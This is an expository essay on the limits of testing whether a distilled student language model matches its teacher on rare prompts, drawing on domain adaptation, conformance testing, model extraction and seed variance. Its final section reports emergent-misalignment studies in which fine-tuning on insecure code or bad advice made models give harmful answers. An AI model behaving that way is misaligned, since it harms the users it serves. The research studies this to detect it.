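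*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if training comes close enough to minimizing the loss, no recurrent network of limited size can tell passages of the model's text from passages of the training text. This is a strong guarantee about typical text, and it covers long passages as well as single tokens. But it applies to text that the model and the training source produce naturally, and someone who types in a password scenario can choose a prompt that either would almost never produce.

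*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that the loss can be a poor predictor of how well a model performs after further training, and that *coverage*, the probability the model gives to high-quality responses, is a better one. It also proves that next-token prediction implicitly pushes a model toward good coverage, so training can produce this useful property even when the loss is a poor guide to whether the model has it. However, a student could give a good response enough probability to count as covered while usually choosing another.

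The loss also doesn't determine how the network represents its inputs internally. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models with a small KL divergence between them can represent their inputs in very different ways.

### A different mix of prompts

So far, the test prompts and the deployment prompts have come from the same distribution. Suppose the company now sells the assistant to a firm whose files contain many more passwords. The two models still disagree on the same prompts, and only the frequency of each prompt changes.

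A prompt x has probability P(x) in the test distribution and Q(x) in deployment. The *density ratio* Q(x)/P(x) is how many times as likely the prompt is in deployment. If this ratio is at most B for every prompt, the disagreement rate in deployment is at most B times the rate in the test distribution, because each disagreement becomes at most B times as frequent. If the rate in the test distribution is at most 3 in 100,000, the rate in deployment is at most 3 in 10,000 when B = 10 and at most 3 percent when B = 1,000. When B is above about 33,000, the bound exceeds 100 percent and gives no information.

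Error can grow by the full factor of B. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example, to which we add numbers here. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label is yes below 0.7, no from 0.7 to 0.9, and yes again above 0.9. The learner must answer yes below some threshold and no above it. The best threshold is 0.7, which is wrong only above 0.9, on 10 percent of inputs. If deployment inputs are instead spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, the density ratio there is 10 and the error rises tenfold, to 100 percent. More data from the original source would only make the learner more certain to choose 0.7.

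In this example, the learner could avoid the problem by giving extra weight to the training inputs above 0.9. It would then move its threshold to 1 and make no errors in deployment. Mohri discusses this kind of correction in the lecture slides *Advanced Machine Learning*, for cases where the correct labels are the same in both distributions. Distillation meets that condition because the same teacher supplies the correct answers in both places. But extra weight can only help with inputs that the training distribution can produce. If deployment includes password scenarios and the logs never do, P(x) is zero for those prompts, the density ratio is infinite, and there is no training example to give extra weight to.

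The company can still calculate an upper limit on the overall error if it knows how often such prompts occur. Suppose they make up one in a thousand deployment prompts and the rest follow the old distribution. Even if the student is wrong on every such prompt, its overall disagreement rate is at most 0.1 percent plus 3 in 100,000. That may be enough for someone who cares about average performance, but the client is asking about the rare prompts, and the student could get all of them wrong without exceeding this limit.

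### The domain-adaptation bound

*Domain adaptation* is the problem of using data from one distribution, the *source*, to learn a function for use on another, the *target*. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for yes/no functions that does not involve the density ratio. For every function h in a hypothesis class H,

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ,

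where S is the source and T is the target.

The first term, error_S(h), is the error rate on the source. For the company, this is how often the student disagrees with the teacher on prompts from the logs, and the held-out test puts an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on it.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the source and target distributions differ, relative to the class H. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of functions in H, between how often the two functions disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. One can estimate it without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and measuring how well it does. But this requires a sample of target inputs, so logs from the source alone are not enough.

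The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single function in H achieves. If λ is large, no function in the class does well on both, so training on the source gives little reason to expect success on the target. Estimating λ requires correct labels for target inputs, which no amount of source data provides.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the function that achieves λ. On the target, the error of h is at most the error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree. That rate is at most ½d(S, T) higher than on the source, where it is at most the sum of the two functions' errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

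Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term, which depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, so with 100,000 unlabeled inputs from each distribution, the extra term is about 7 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the term would still be about 95 points with a trillion inputs from each distribution. The formula is therefore of little direct use for large neural networks, but it shows what a guarantee depends on.

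The company also has to choose H, which must contain the student. If H also contains the teacher's function, λ is zero, because the teacher agrees with itself everywhere. But a class broad enough to contain both may also contain two functions that agree on every invoice and disagree on every password scenario. With such a class and a target made up only of password scenarios, ½d(S, T) would be 1, and the bound would exceed 100 percent. A narrower class, such as functions that treat passwords the way they treat bank card numbers, could make the divergence much smaller. The client would then need some reason to believe that the student belongs to the class and that λ is small, meaning that some function in the class matches the teacher on passwords.

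### Why a better algorithm would not help

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* shows that neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough on its own for any learner that has labeled data only from the source, however many unlabeled inputs it also has from the target. This is true even under *covariate shift*, where the same labeling rule applies in both distributions. A small divergence and a small λ are enough together, with or without covariate shift.

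One of their examples uses thresholds again. Let the source be the odd multiples of 0.01 between 0 and 1, all labeled no, and let the target be the even multiples, all labeled yes. The odd and even points are so close together that thresholds can barely distinguish the two distributions. The source and target share no inputs, so a single labeling rule covers both. Each distribution also has a threshold that labels it perfectly, but any threshold that gets the source right is wrong on almost all of the target, and λ is close to 1.

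The proof compares two possible labeling rules that agree on the source and give opposite answers everywhere on the target. The learner receives the same data under both rules. Whatever function it returns, its target errors under the two rules add to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. So for every learner and every sample size, there is a labeling rule under which the learner's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

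In the company's case, the two labeling rules correspond to two possible teachers that answer every invoice identically but treat stray passwords in opposite ways. More invoices would not help the engineers tell which teacher they have, and neither would password scenarios without the teacher's answers. But while the old model is still running, they can give it those scenarios and record what it does.

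## When do finitely many queries settle a function completely?

A finite set of queries, meaning inputs that the evaluator chooses, can determine a function at every input if the hypothesis class is narrow enough. For example, any k + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree at most k, but without the limit on degree, they don't determine its value at any other input. Similar results exist for simple machines and small neural networks. Each result assumes some limit on how complicated the function can be, so we need to know how many queries are needed under that limit and what reason there is to believe the function satisfies it.

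### Machines with a limited number of states

A *finite-state machine* is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each input symbol, it produces an output and moves to a next state, both of which depend only on the symbol and the current state. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses a turnstile as an example. It has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and further coins have no effect. When someone pushes the bar, a locked turnstile stays shut, while an unlocked one lets one person through and locks again.

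Suppose a tester can insert coins into a turnstile and push its bar but can't see the mechanism. In 1956 Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify such a machine without some prior assumption about it, because some different machine would pass the same tests. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, trace the field to Moore's paper. Vaandrager and Melse explain that if the longest test has N inputs, another machine can copy the original for the first N inputs and behave differently afterward. A turnstile that works normally for 1,000 inputs and then lets everyone through free would pass every test of up to 1,000 inputs.

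That faulty turnstile has to keep count, so it needs about 2,000 states instead of two. A tester who knows that the machine has at most two states can rule it out. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gives a method for building *complete* test suites from a limit on the number of states. A test suite is complete if every machine within the limit that passes it agrees with the specification on all input sequences, however long. Vaandrager and Melse credit M. P. Vasilevskii with discovering the method independently. The method requires a reliable way to reset the machine to its starting state between tests.

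For the turnstile, three tests are enough:

- Push, push. The bar should stay shut both times.
- Coin, coin, push. The push should let someone through.
- Coin, push, push. The first push should let someone through and the second should not.

Suppose a machine with at most two states passes all three tests. It blocks a push at the start but allows one after a coin, so it must be in a different state each time, and these are its only two states. The first test shows that a blocked push leaves the machine in its starting state, because the next push is blocked too. The second shows that another coin leaves it unlocked, and the third shows that a successful push locks it again. This covers both inputs in both states. The eight inputs in these tests therefore determine how the machine responds to any sequence of coins and pushes.

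Chow's general method follows the same pattern. The tester brings the machine to each state, applies each input, and then applies short sequences that distinguish the states. If the specification has n states but the machine may have up to m, the tester also inserts every sequence of up to m − n inputs before the distinguishing sequences.

Chow tried the method with pencil and paper on real designs, assuming no extra states. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests, which exposed eight errors. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 tests. Testing every transition, or even every pair of successive transitions, could have missed one of the module's errors. Lee and Yannakakis report that, with a reliable reset and no extra states, the total length of the tests grows at most in proportion to pn³, where p is the number of input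 symbols and n is the number of states. This makes it practical to test machines with hundreds of states.

### The price of extra states

The tests can't determine m. Chow leaves it to human judgment, and the guarantee fails if the guess is too low. Vaandrager and Melse give a set of five tests that is complete for the turnstile if the machine has at most three states. They also describe a five-state machine that passes all five tests but goes wrong on the sequence coin, push, coin, push.

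The number of tests needed can grow quickly as m increases, as a combination lock illustrates. Suppose the specification has one state and answers 0 to every symbol, and the only symbols are A and B. The lock also answers 0, except that it answers 1 when the first twenty symbols after a reset match a secret combination. It needs twenty states to track its progress through the combination and one more for after a wrong symbol, so it has twenty more states than the specification. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and the tester can try only one after each reset. To rule out every such lock, the tester must try them all, because a lock could use any combination that was skipped.

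Each extra state multiplies the number of tests by the size of the alphabet. A 21st extra state would double the total to about two million. If the alphabet is a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, five extra states require 50,000⁵ tests, or about 3 × 10²³. Running them would take about ten million years at a billion tests a second. A student that copied its teacher perfectly except after one particular five-token phrase would be a lock of this kind.

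Simão, Petrenko and Yevtushenko (2009), in *Generating Reduced Tests for FSMs with Extra States*, note that complete tests should include all sequences of a length set by the number of extra states. They see room to reduce testing only in how a tester arranges those sequences into tests.

Vaandrager and Melse argue that a small limit on extra states is usually unrealistic, because each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. They propose instead that the tester list some familiar input sequences and assume that every state of the machine can be reached by one of them followed by at most k more inputs. In their example, a model of a TCP server (a program that manages internet connections) has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the assumption allows machines with up to 9,309 states. Some existing test methods are complete for this larger class, and here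 they need about 121,000 sequences, each followed by a check of the state reached. If the tester assumed only that there were at most 9,309 states, the number of sequences needed would have more than 10,000 digits.

To see whether the assumption holds in practice, Vaandrager and Melse also examined 261 models of programs that implement four security protocols. In 252 of them, every state was within three inputs of a familiar sequence. The other nine were all faulty, and tests that are complete for k = 3 would have caught the faults. A test of a new program can't provide this kind of support for its own assumption. However, other researchers had inferred the 261 models from the programs' inputs and outputs, so the models may be wrong. Vaandrager and Melse also warn that the assumption may fail for other software, such as control programs in which an early choice restricts behavior only much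 later. The same can happen in conversations with an assistant, where an instruction in the first message may affect a reply many pages later.

The company's Mamba student is, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine, because a computer stores its fixed-size state in a finite number of bits. But if the state is a million 16-bit numbers, it can take up to 2^16,000,000 values. The company knows this limit is correct, but it is too large for any tester to use.

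### Recovering a neural network

For some neural networks, the architecture is a more useful constraint. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) describes a theorem that Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 about networks whose units apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. If two such networks give the same output on every input, they have the same weights apart from the order of the units and certain changes of sign. The sign changes are unavoidable because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), so reversing the signs of a unit's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

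Fefferman's theorem does not apply to some special arrangements of weights. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) describes it as the first identifiability result for networks with several layers, and then settles which tanh networks are identifiable. But these results assume that the output is known at every input, which no finite set of queries provides.

Finite queries can be enough for networks built from *ReLU* units. A ReLU unit returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so the network's function consists of straight pieces joined at bends. Suppose a network has one input and a single ReLU unit, and its outputs at 0, 1, 4 and 5 are 1, 1, 5 and 7. The graph of such a network has one bend and is flat on one side of it. Here it must be flat at height 1 on the left and follow the line 2x − 3 on the right. The two lines meet at x = 2, so the function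 is

f(x) = 1 + 2·max(0, x − 2)

at every x. If the network might have a second unit, its graph could bend again beyond 5, and the four outputs would not determine f(10). Even with one unit, the queries leave the weights partly open. Doubling the weights into the unit and halving the weight out of it gives the same function.

When a network has more than one input, the bends lie along flat surfaces instead of at single points. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) proves that queries can recover a small network by locating these surfaces. Each surface gives one unit's incoming weights up to a scale factor, because the equation of a flat surface is unique up to such a factor. Further queries recover the remaining weights.

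Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used this approach in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* to recover a trained network with 100,000 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits. They needed about three million queries and less than an hour. Their copy agreed with the original to within about 0.00000003 on all inputs, including those that look nothing like handwriting, which a test on ordinary digit images would not cover.

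The computing time for their method grows exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) gave a polynomial-time method and applied it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units each and about 1.2 million parameters. Extraction is harder when an attacker sees only the network's output label, not the numbers behind it. For this case, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reports recovering about one million parameters. It presents this as a proof of concept for the parts of the attack and leaves a fully optimized end-to-end version to future work.

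The target network's architecture may be unknown. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, used a form of distillation to recover it. They trained several larger student networks to imitate the target, then looked for units with the same incoming weights across students. These shared units correspond to the target's own. The method recovered the weights of trained networks and overestimated their layer sizes by less than 10 percent. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) also addresses this case.

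These methods are far from covering language models. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically need a network that calculates with 64-bit numbers, and that they work only on relatively small or simple ReLU architectures. It concludes that they do not apply to the larger image networks it studies, which use 16-bit numbers. Rounding makes it harder to find exactly where a function bends. The one-billion-parameter teacher that Moudgil and colleagues distilled is also about 800 times the size of the largest network described above. Standard Transformers use exponentials to compare tokens, so their functions don't consist of straight pieces. Users also can't change a prompt by tiny amounts, only by whole tokens.

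The company trained the student, so it already has the student's weights and doesn't need to recover them. Even with the weights of both models, though, it doesn't know where their outputs differ. It can calculate either model's output for any prompt it thinks of, but not for all prompts.

### The smallest sufficient set of examples

In learning theory, a *teaching set* for a function is a set of labeled examples that no other function in the class fits. The *teaching dimension* of a class, a term from 1990s work by Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns, is the size of the smallest teaching set for the function that is hardest to single out. A complete test suite is a teaching set for the specification, with whole input sequences as the examples.

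A threshold function on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 answers yes up to some number and no above it. Two examples are enough to identify any threshold. If the answer is yes at 637 and no at 638, only one threshold fits. By contrast, the class of all yes-or-no functions on ten-bit inputs has a teaching dimension of 1,024, because the examples must include every input.

A small class can also have a high teaching dimension. Suppose a class has only 1,025 functions: one that reports every stray password, and 1,024 others that each make an exception for a different ten-bit input. One example is enough to single out a function with an exception, since no other function in the class makes that exception. But to single out the function with no exceptions, the examples must cover all 1,024 inputs. One query can therefore prove that a model has a fault, while ruling out every possible fault may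 take as many queries as there are inputs. The combination lock is difficult to test for the same reason.

The teaching dimension is defined for someone who already knows the target function and chooses the examples. Someone who doesn't know it may need many more queries. With the thresholds, an evaluator who doesn't know where the answer changes can find out in about ten queries by repeatedly halving the range. In distillation, the company is closer to knowing the target, because it can run the teacher on any prompt. If it had a suitable class, it could choose the prompts that best distinguish the teacher's function from the alternatives and check whether the student gives the same answers.

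### A weaker guarantee for a finite class

If an evaluator only needs the error to be low on average, random samples are enough. Suppose a finite class H contains the target function and a learner picks any function in H that fits all m examples in a random sample. If

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen function has an error rate of at most ε on new inputs from the same distribution.

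To see why, take a function whose error rate is above ε. The probability that it fits all m examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e⁻ᵋᵐ. There are at most |H| such functions, so the probability that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e⁻ᵋᵐ. The formula gives the value of m that makes this bound equal to δ.

Suppose a program's behavior depends on 1,000 yes-or-no settings, each of which determines the answer for one kind of document. The class then has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions. For an error rate of 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence, ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.05. Since ln 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 693 and ln 20 is about 3, the formula requires about 696,000 samples. But an evaluator who can choose the documents needs only 1,000 queries, one for each kind, to learn the program's answer to every document.

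The random sample leaves more of the function undetermined, because it can miss rare kinds of document and always misses any kind the source never produces. The learner could get the settings for those documents wrong and still satisfy the guarantee.

Most of the 696,000 samples protect against a bad choice from a large class. If the engineers instead test one finished student on fresh prompts, as in the earlier calculation, about 3,000 prompts without a disagreement give the same 0.1 percent limit at the same confidence.

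### The class that a language model would need

To settle a language model's behavior with finitely many queries, the company would need a class small enough to test and known to contain the model. For the student, the obvious choice is the set of functions its architecture can compute. If the student has a billion 16-bit weights, that class has up to 2^(16 billion) members. Even the average guarantee would require about 11 trillion samples for an error rate of 0.1 percent. Exact identification looks hopeless, because a network of that size has ample room to store an exception for one five-token phrase.

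If the student belonged to the narrower class described earlier, whose functions treat stray passwords the way they treat stray bank card numbers, queries about card numbers would answer the client's question. But the company has no proof that the student belongs to that class. The architecture permits functions outside it, so any argument that the student belongs would have to rely on what training tends to produce.

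## Do neural networks' inductive biases settle what they do on unfamiliar inputs?

Training arrives at some of the functions that fit its data far more often than others, and researchers have measured several of these biases. A strong bias can make a network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs predictable, though that behavior may be unwanted. When the bias is weak, two runs of the same training program can produce models that behave differently on those inputs.

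### Where the preferences come from

Most networks start with random weights. A training algorithm, usually some form of *stochastic gradient descent*, takes a small batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The result can depend on the architecture, the starting weights, the rule for updating the weights (the *optimizer*) and the order of the examples. Engineers choose the architecture and the optimizer, while the starting weights and the order usually depend on a *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator.

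*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes an experiment that separated the effects of random starting weights and random data order, using language models with 300 million parameters and five training runs per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either influence alone therefore produced nearly as much variation as both together. The differences in loss were tiny, but models with nearly the same average loss can still differ greatly on rare prompts.

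A network's architecture can determine which of two rules it learns when both fit the training data. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, trained several architectures on such data. For example, if every training string has nine letters, "copy the middle letter" and "copy the fifth letter" both fit, and only a string of another length can distinguish them. Transformers and LSTMs tended to learn rules based on a string's structure, such as copying the middle letter. Convolutional networks, which slide a small window along the input, tended to learn rules based on linear position.

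Goldblum and colleagues conclude that networks generalize mostly because of their architecture, not the optimizer, since the architecture makes functions that generalize occupy more of the space of possible weights. They point out that networks can generalize well when they train on all the examples at once, or even without gradients. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) also treat the optimizer as secondary in the networks they study, but they think it may matter more in large models such as GPT-4.

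Not every network starts from random weights, and other starting weights have inductive biases of their own. Moudgil and colleagues started their student from weights that imitate a form of attention, and anyone who fine-tunes a language model starts from weights already trained on a vast amount of text.

### Measuring the preference for simple functions

One can measure a network's bias toward some functions over others before training by giving it random weights many times and recording which function it computes each time. Mingard and colleagues did this 100 million times for each network they studied. The inputs were seven bits long, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible yes-or-no functions. They wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and estimated its complexity K, in bits, with a compression method.

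Individual simple functions turned up far more often than individual complex ones. In a typical network, the probability of a particular function was roughly proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the function's complexity in bits, so each extra bit halved that probability. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. The two effects cancel, so random weights are about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one, even though almost all functions are complex.

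With a slightly weaker preference for simplicity, complex functions would dominate. Suppose each function's probability fell as 2⁻⁰·⁹ᴷ. The functions with complexity K would then have a combined probability proportional to 2ᴷ × 2⁻⁰·⁹ᴷ = 2⁰·¹ᴷ, so those with a complexity of 120 bits would together be 1,024 times as likely as those with 20 bits.

Mingard and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of the preference. In networks with tanh units, a wider spread of random starting weights weakens it. They trained two such networks, one with a stronger preference than the other, on 64 of the 128 inputs until each fitted them perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. The network with the stronger preference made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

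Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute the function f, and let S be the training data. If f fits S, then

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the combined probability of all the functions that fit. If f does not fit, P(f | S) is zero. The data rule out some functions but leave the relative odds of the others unchanged. This formula describes drawing random weights until some happen to fit, which is not how anyone trains a network. However, the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found was close to what the formula predicted, for several targets and training set sizes.

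The same pattern appeared in networks that classify images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, although these networks were too large for the full calculation. Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas grew longer. Untrained versions of GPT-2, with random weights, also favored simple, repetitive sequences.

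This is good evidence that fitting the data and generalizing to similar inputs often go together. It is weaker evidence about the password scenario, because in the seven-bit experiments the untested half of the inputs was of the same kind as the tested half. Mingard and colleagues also found that the network with the stronger preference often learned a function simpler than the target. Suppose the teacher follows a general rule with one exception, such as reporting stray passwords, and the data contain no example of the exception. A student with this preference may well learn the rule without it.

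### Simple in which language?

A function's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. Even a small constant can matter when each extra bit halves a function's probability. Suppose one rule takes 20 bits to describe in one language and a competing rule takes 25. The first rule is then 32 times as probable as the second. In another language, whose description lengths differ from those in the first by at most five bits, the first rule could take 25 bits and the second 20, which would make the second rule 32 times as probable as the first.

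Goodman made a similar point about his word "grue". In English, "grue" needs a longer definition than "green" because its definition mentions a date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date and green after it) would need to mention the date to define "green". Both speakers could prefer the simplest hypothesis and still disagree about what color emeralds will be after the date.

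A network's architecture acts somewhat like a programming language, with the weights as the program. A function that needs only a few precisely set weights in one architecture may need many in another. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's results are consistent with this: a Transformer learned the structural rule more easily, and a convolutional network the positional rule. The company's teacher and student also have different architectures, so even if both are biased toward simple functions, a function that is simple for one may not be simple for the other.

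Some architectures have little bias toward simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (2024) used three measures, including compressibility, to assess the simplicity of the functions computed by networks with random weights. That simplicity depended on common components, such as ReLU units and layer normalization (which rescales the values inside a network). ReLU networks were biased toward simple functions at any depth and with weights of any size. With other kinds of unit, changing the size of the weights could weaken the bias, and one design avoided it entirely. *Neural Redshift* also cautions that no single complexity score fully describes an architecture's biases, since two networks can score the same and still favor very different functions.

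### How ReLU networks extrapolate

Researchers can describe fairly exactly how one family of networks behaves outside the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary feedforward ReLU networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction, on a range of functions. The networks could fit curves well within the range of the training data, but outside it their outputs soon followed straight lines along any direction from the origin. A straight line fitted to these outputs explained more than 99 percent of the variation.

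Suppose a network has learned x² between −1 and 1 and continues beyond 1 in a straight line with slope 2, the slope of x² at x = 1. At x = 10, it would return 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, while the correct answer is 100. More examples between −1 and 1 would not remove the error.

Any ReLU network becomes linear far enough from the origin in a given direction, because its function has a finite number of linear pieces. Xu and colleagues showed that trained networks do so close to the training data. They proved this for infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in infinitely small steps. As the distance t from the origin grows, the network's slope approaches a fixed value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In their experiments, deeper networks of ordinary size behaved the same way.

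Xu and colleagues also proved that if the target is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin, the network learns the target everywhere, including far outside the training range. If the data leave out some directions, it can fail. They compare the missing directions to missing combinations of features, as in a collection of photographs where camels appear only in deserts.

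Other units extrapolate differently. Networks with tanh units could extrapolate a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but could not extrapolate other functions. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated a quadratic correctly, while four-layer networks with the same units did not. An engineer who knows the form of the target can design the network to suit it. Xu and colleagues built suitable steps into networks that process graphs, and these networks then worked on graphs larger than any in their training data.

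So an inductive bias can largely determine how a network extrapolates without making its answers correct. To predict whether the company's student and teacher will agree, we would need to know how both extrapolate. We cannot learn this about language models from these results, because the theorem covers neither Transformers nor Mamba, and a prompt about passwords differs from a prompt about invoices in more than size.

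### Equal scores, different behavior

In the late 2010s and early 2020s, several researchers tested how far one training recipe determines a model's behavior by repeating the training with different random seeds. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took BERT, an early Transformer that Google had trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

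On new sentences from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the sentences on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the models relied on shortcuts. In one type of question, the model must classify whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that predicts implication whenever both sentences contain the same words gets this wrong. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, where chance was 50 percent.

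The models were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories, and almost all the variation came from the one that includes the doctor and lawyer example. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up that looked at the weights of the same 100 models. The weights of models that used grammar lay in a different region from those of models that relied on shared words, with a barrier of higher loss between the two regions. The same training recipe could therefore reach either of two distinct solutions, depending on chance.

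D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named this problem *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. They distinguish this from a mismatch between the training data and the task, which would give identically trained models the same faults, whereas underspecification makes their faults differ.

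D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic in which β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 1.3 and D = 1 and when β = 0.35 and D = 20. The two pairs therefore fit early case counts equally well, but at the epidemic's peak about 3 percent of the population is infected at once under the first pair and about 58 percent under the second. D'Amour and colleagues showed that the value of D at which a fitting program starts determines which forecast it returns.

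They found the same problem in real medical data. They built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different choice among genetic variants that tend to occur together. The models did about equally well on British patients, but their performance varied much more on other patients. A model's rank in the British group was weakly correlated with its rank in the other group (0.135). They also report underspecification in neural networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records.

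These systems are old and small by current standards, but more recent work finds similar effects. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech recognition model from the same initial weights with six different seeds. The resulting models' word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by 8.57 points on recordings from another public collection. Choosing the model with the best ordinary test score would have meant choosing the one that did worst on the unfamiliar recordings. For an eight-billion-parameter version trained with three seeds, the spread on unfamiliar recordings was smaller, at 2.66 points, compared with 0.06 on familiar ones.

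Ginjala and colleagues also looked at gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. With 460 hours of clean speech, these gaps often depended more on the seed than on how heavily the system compressed its audio. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed had less influence but still some. Its influence was larger with 460 hours of clean speech than with 100, so adding data did not always reduce it. Repeating the 460 hours three times also increased it.

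Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied models trained from scratch, with 14 million to 410 million parameters and five seeds per size. They measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of models that differed only in their seed. At first, the models learned roughly how common each token is, and their predictions converged. When the models began to use context, their predictions diverged, although every model was improving. Larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. The finished models agreed well on frequent tokens. On infrequent tokens, they agreed less than they had before training, when they all gave every token nearly the same probability.

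Other behavior depends very little on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds across 3,264 combinations of a grammatical phenomenon and a training condition. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.02, and 90 percent of the gaps were 0.16 or less. The seed seems to matter most where the data do little to constrain the model's behavior, and the client's question is about such cases.

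The company could apply D'Amour and colleagues' method by training several students with different seeds and giving each the password scenario. If the students disagreed, the training recipe would not determine the answer. If ten out of ten reported the password, the engineers could say at 95 percent confidence that at most about 26 percent of seeds would produce a student that doesn't report it. That limit applies only to one wording of one scenario. The students could also agree with each other but differ from the teacher, because they share an architecture that the teacher lacks.

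### When narrow training changes behavior broadly

Fine-tuning can also push a model consistently toward behavior that its training data never showed. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that such training can lead to misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to code, such as power or social issues. On a selected set of non-coding questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original gave none. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

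In one of their control experiments, the user asked for similar insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. The code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. The models seem to have also learned something from the context, perhaps that the assistant was willing to harm its users.

The size of the effect varies. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, gave misaligned answers about 5 percent of the time after training on the insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Because the training data also differed, these figures do not show which model is more susceptible. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*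 describes further cases in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with training data such as bad medical advice. In some of these cases, the researchers changed the model only through a very small add-on to its weights.

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way, and that narrow function would also fit the training data. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions work that uses a KL-divergence penalty to look for fine-tuning that avoids making the model broadly harmful. Without such a penalty, the models often became broadly harmful. A preference for simplicity may have helped cause this, because "be harmful" may be a simpler adjustment than "be harmful, but only when writing code" for a model that already represents harmful characters.

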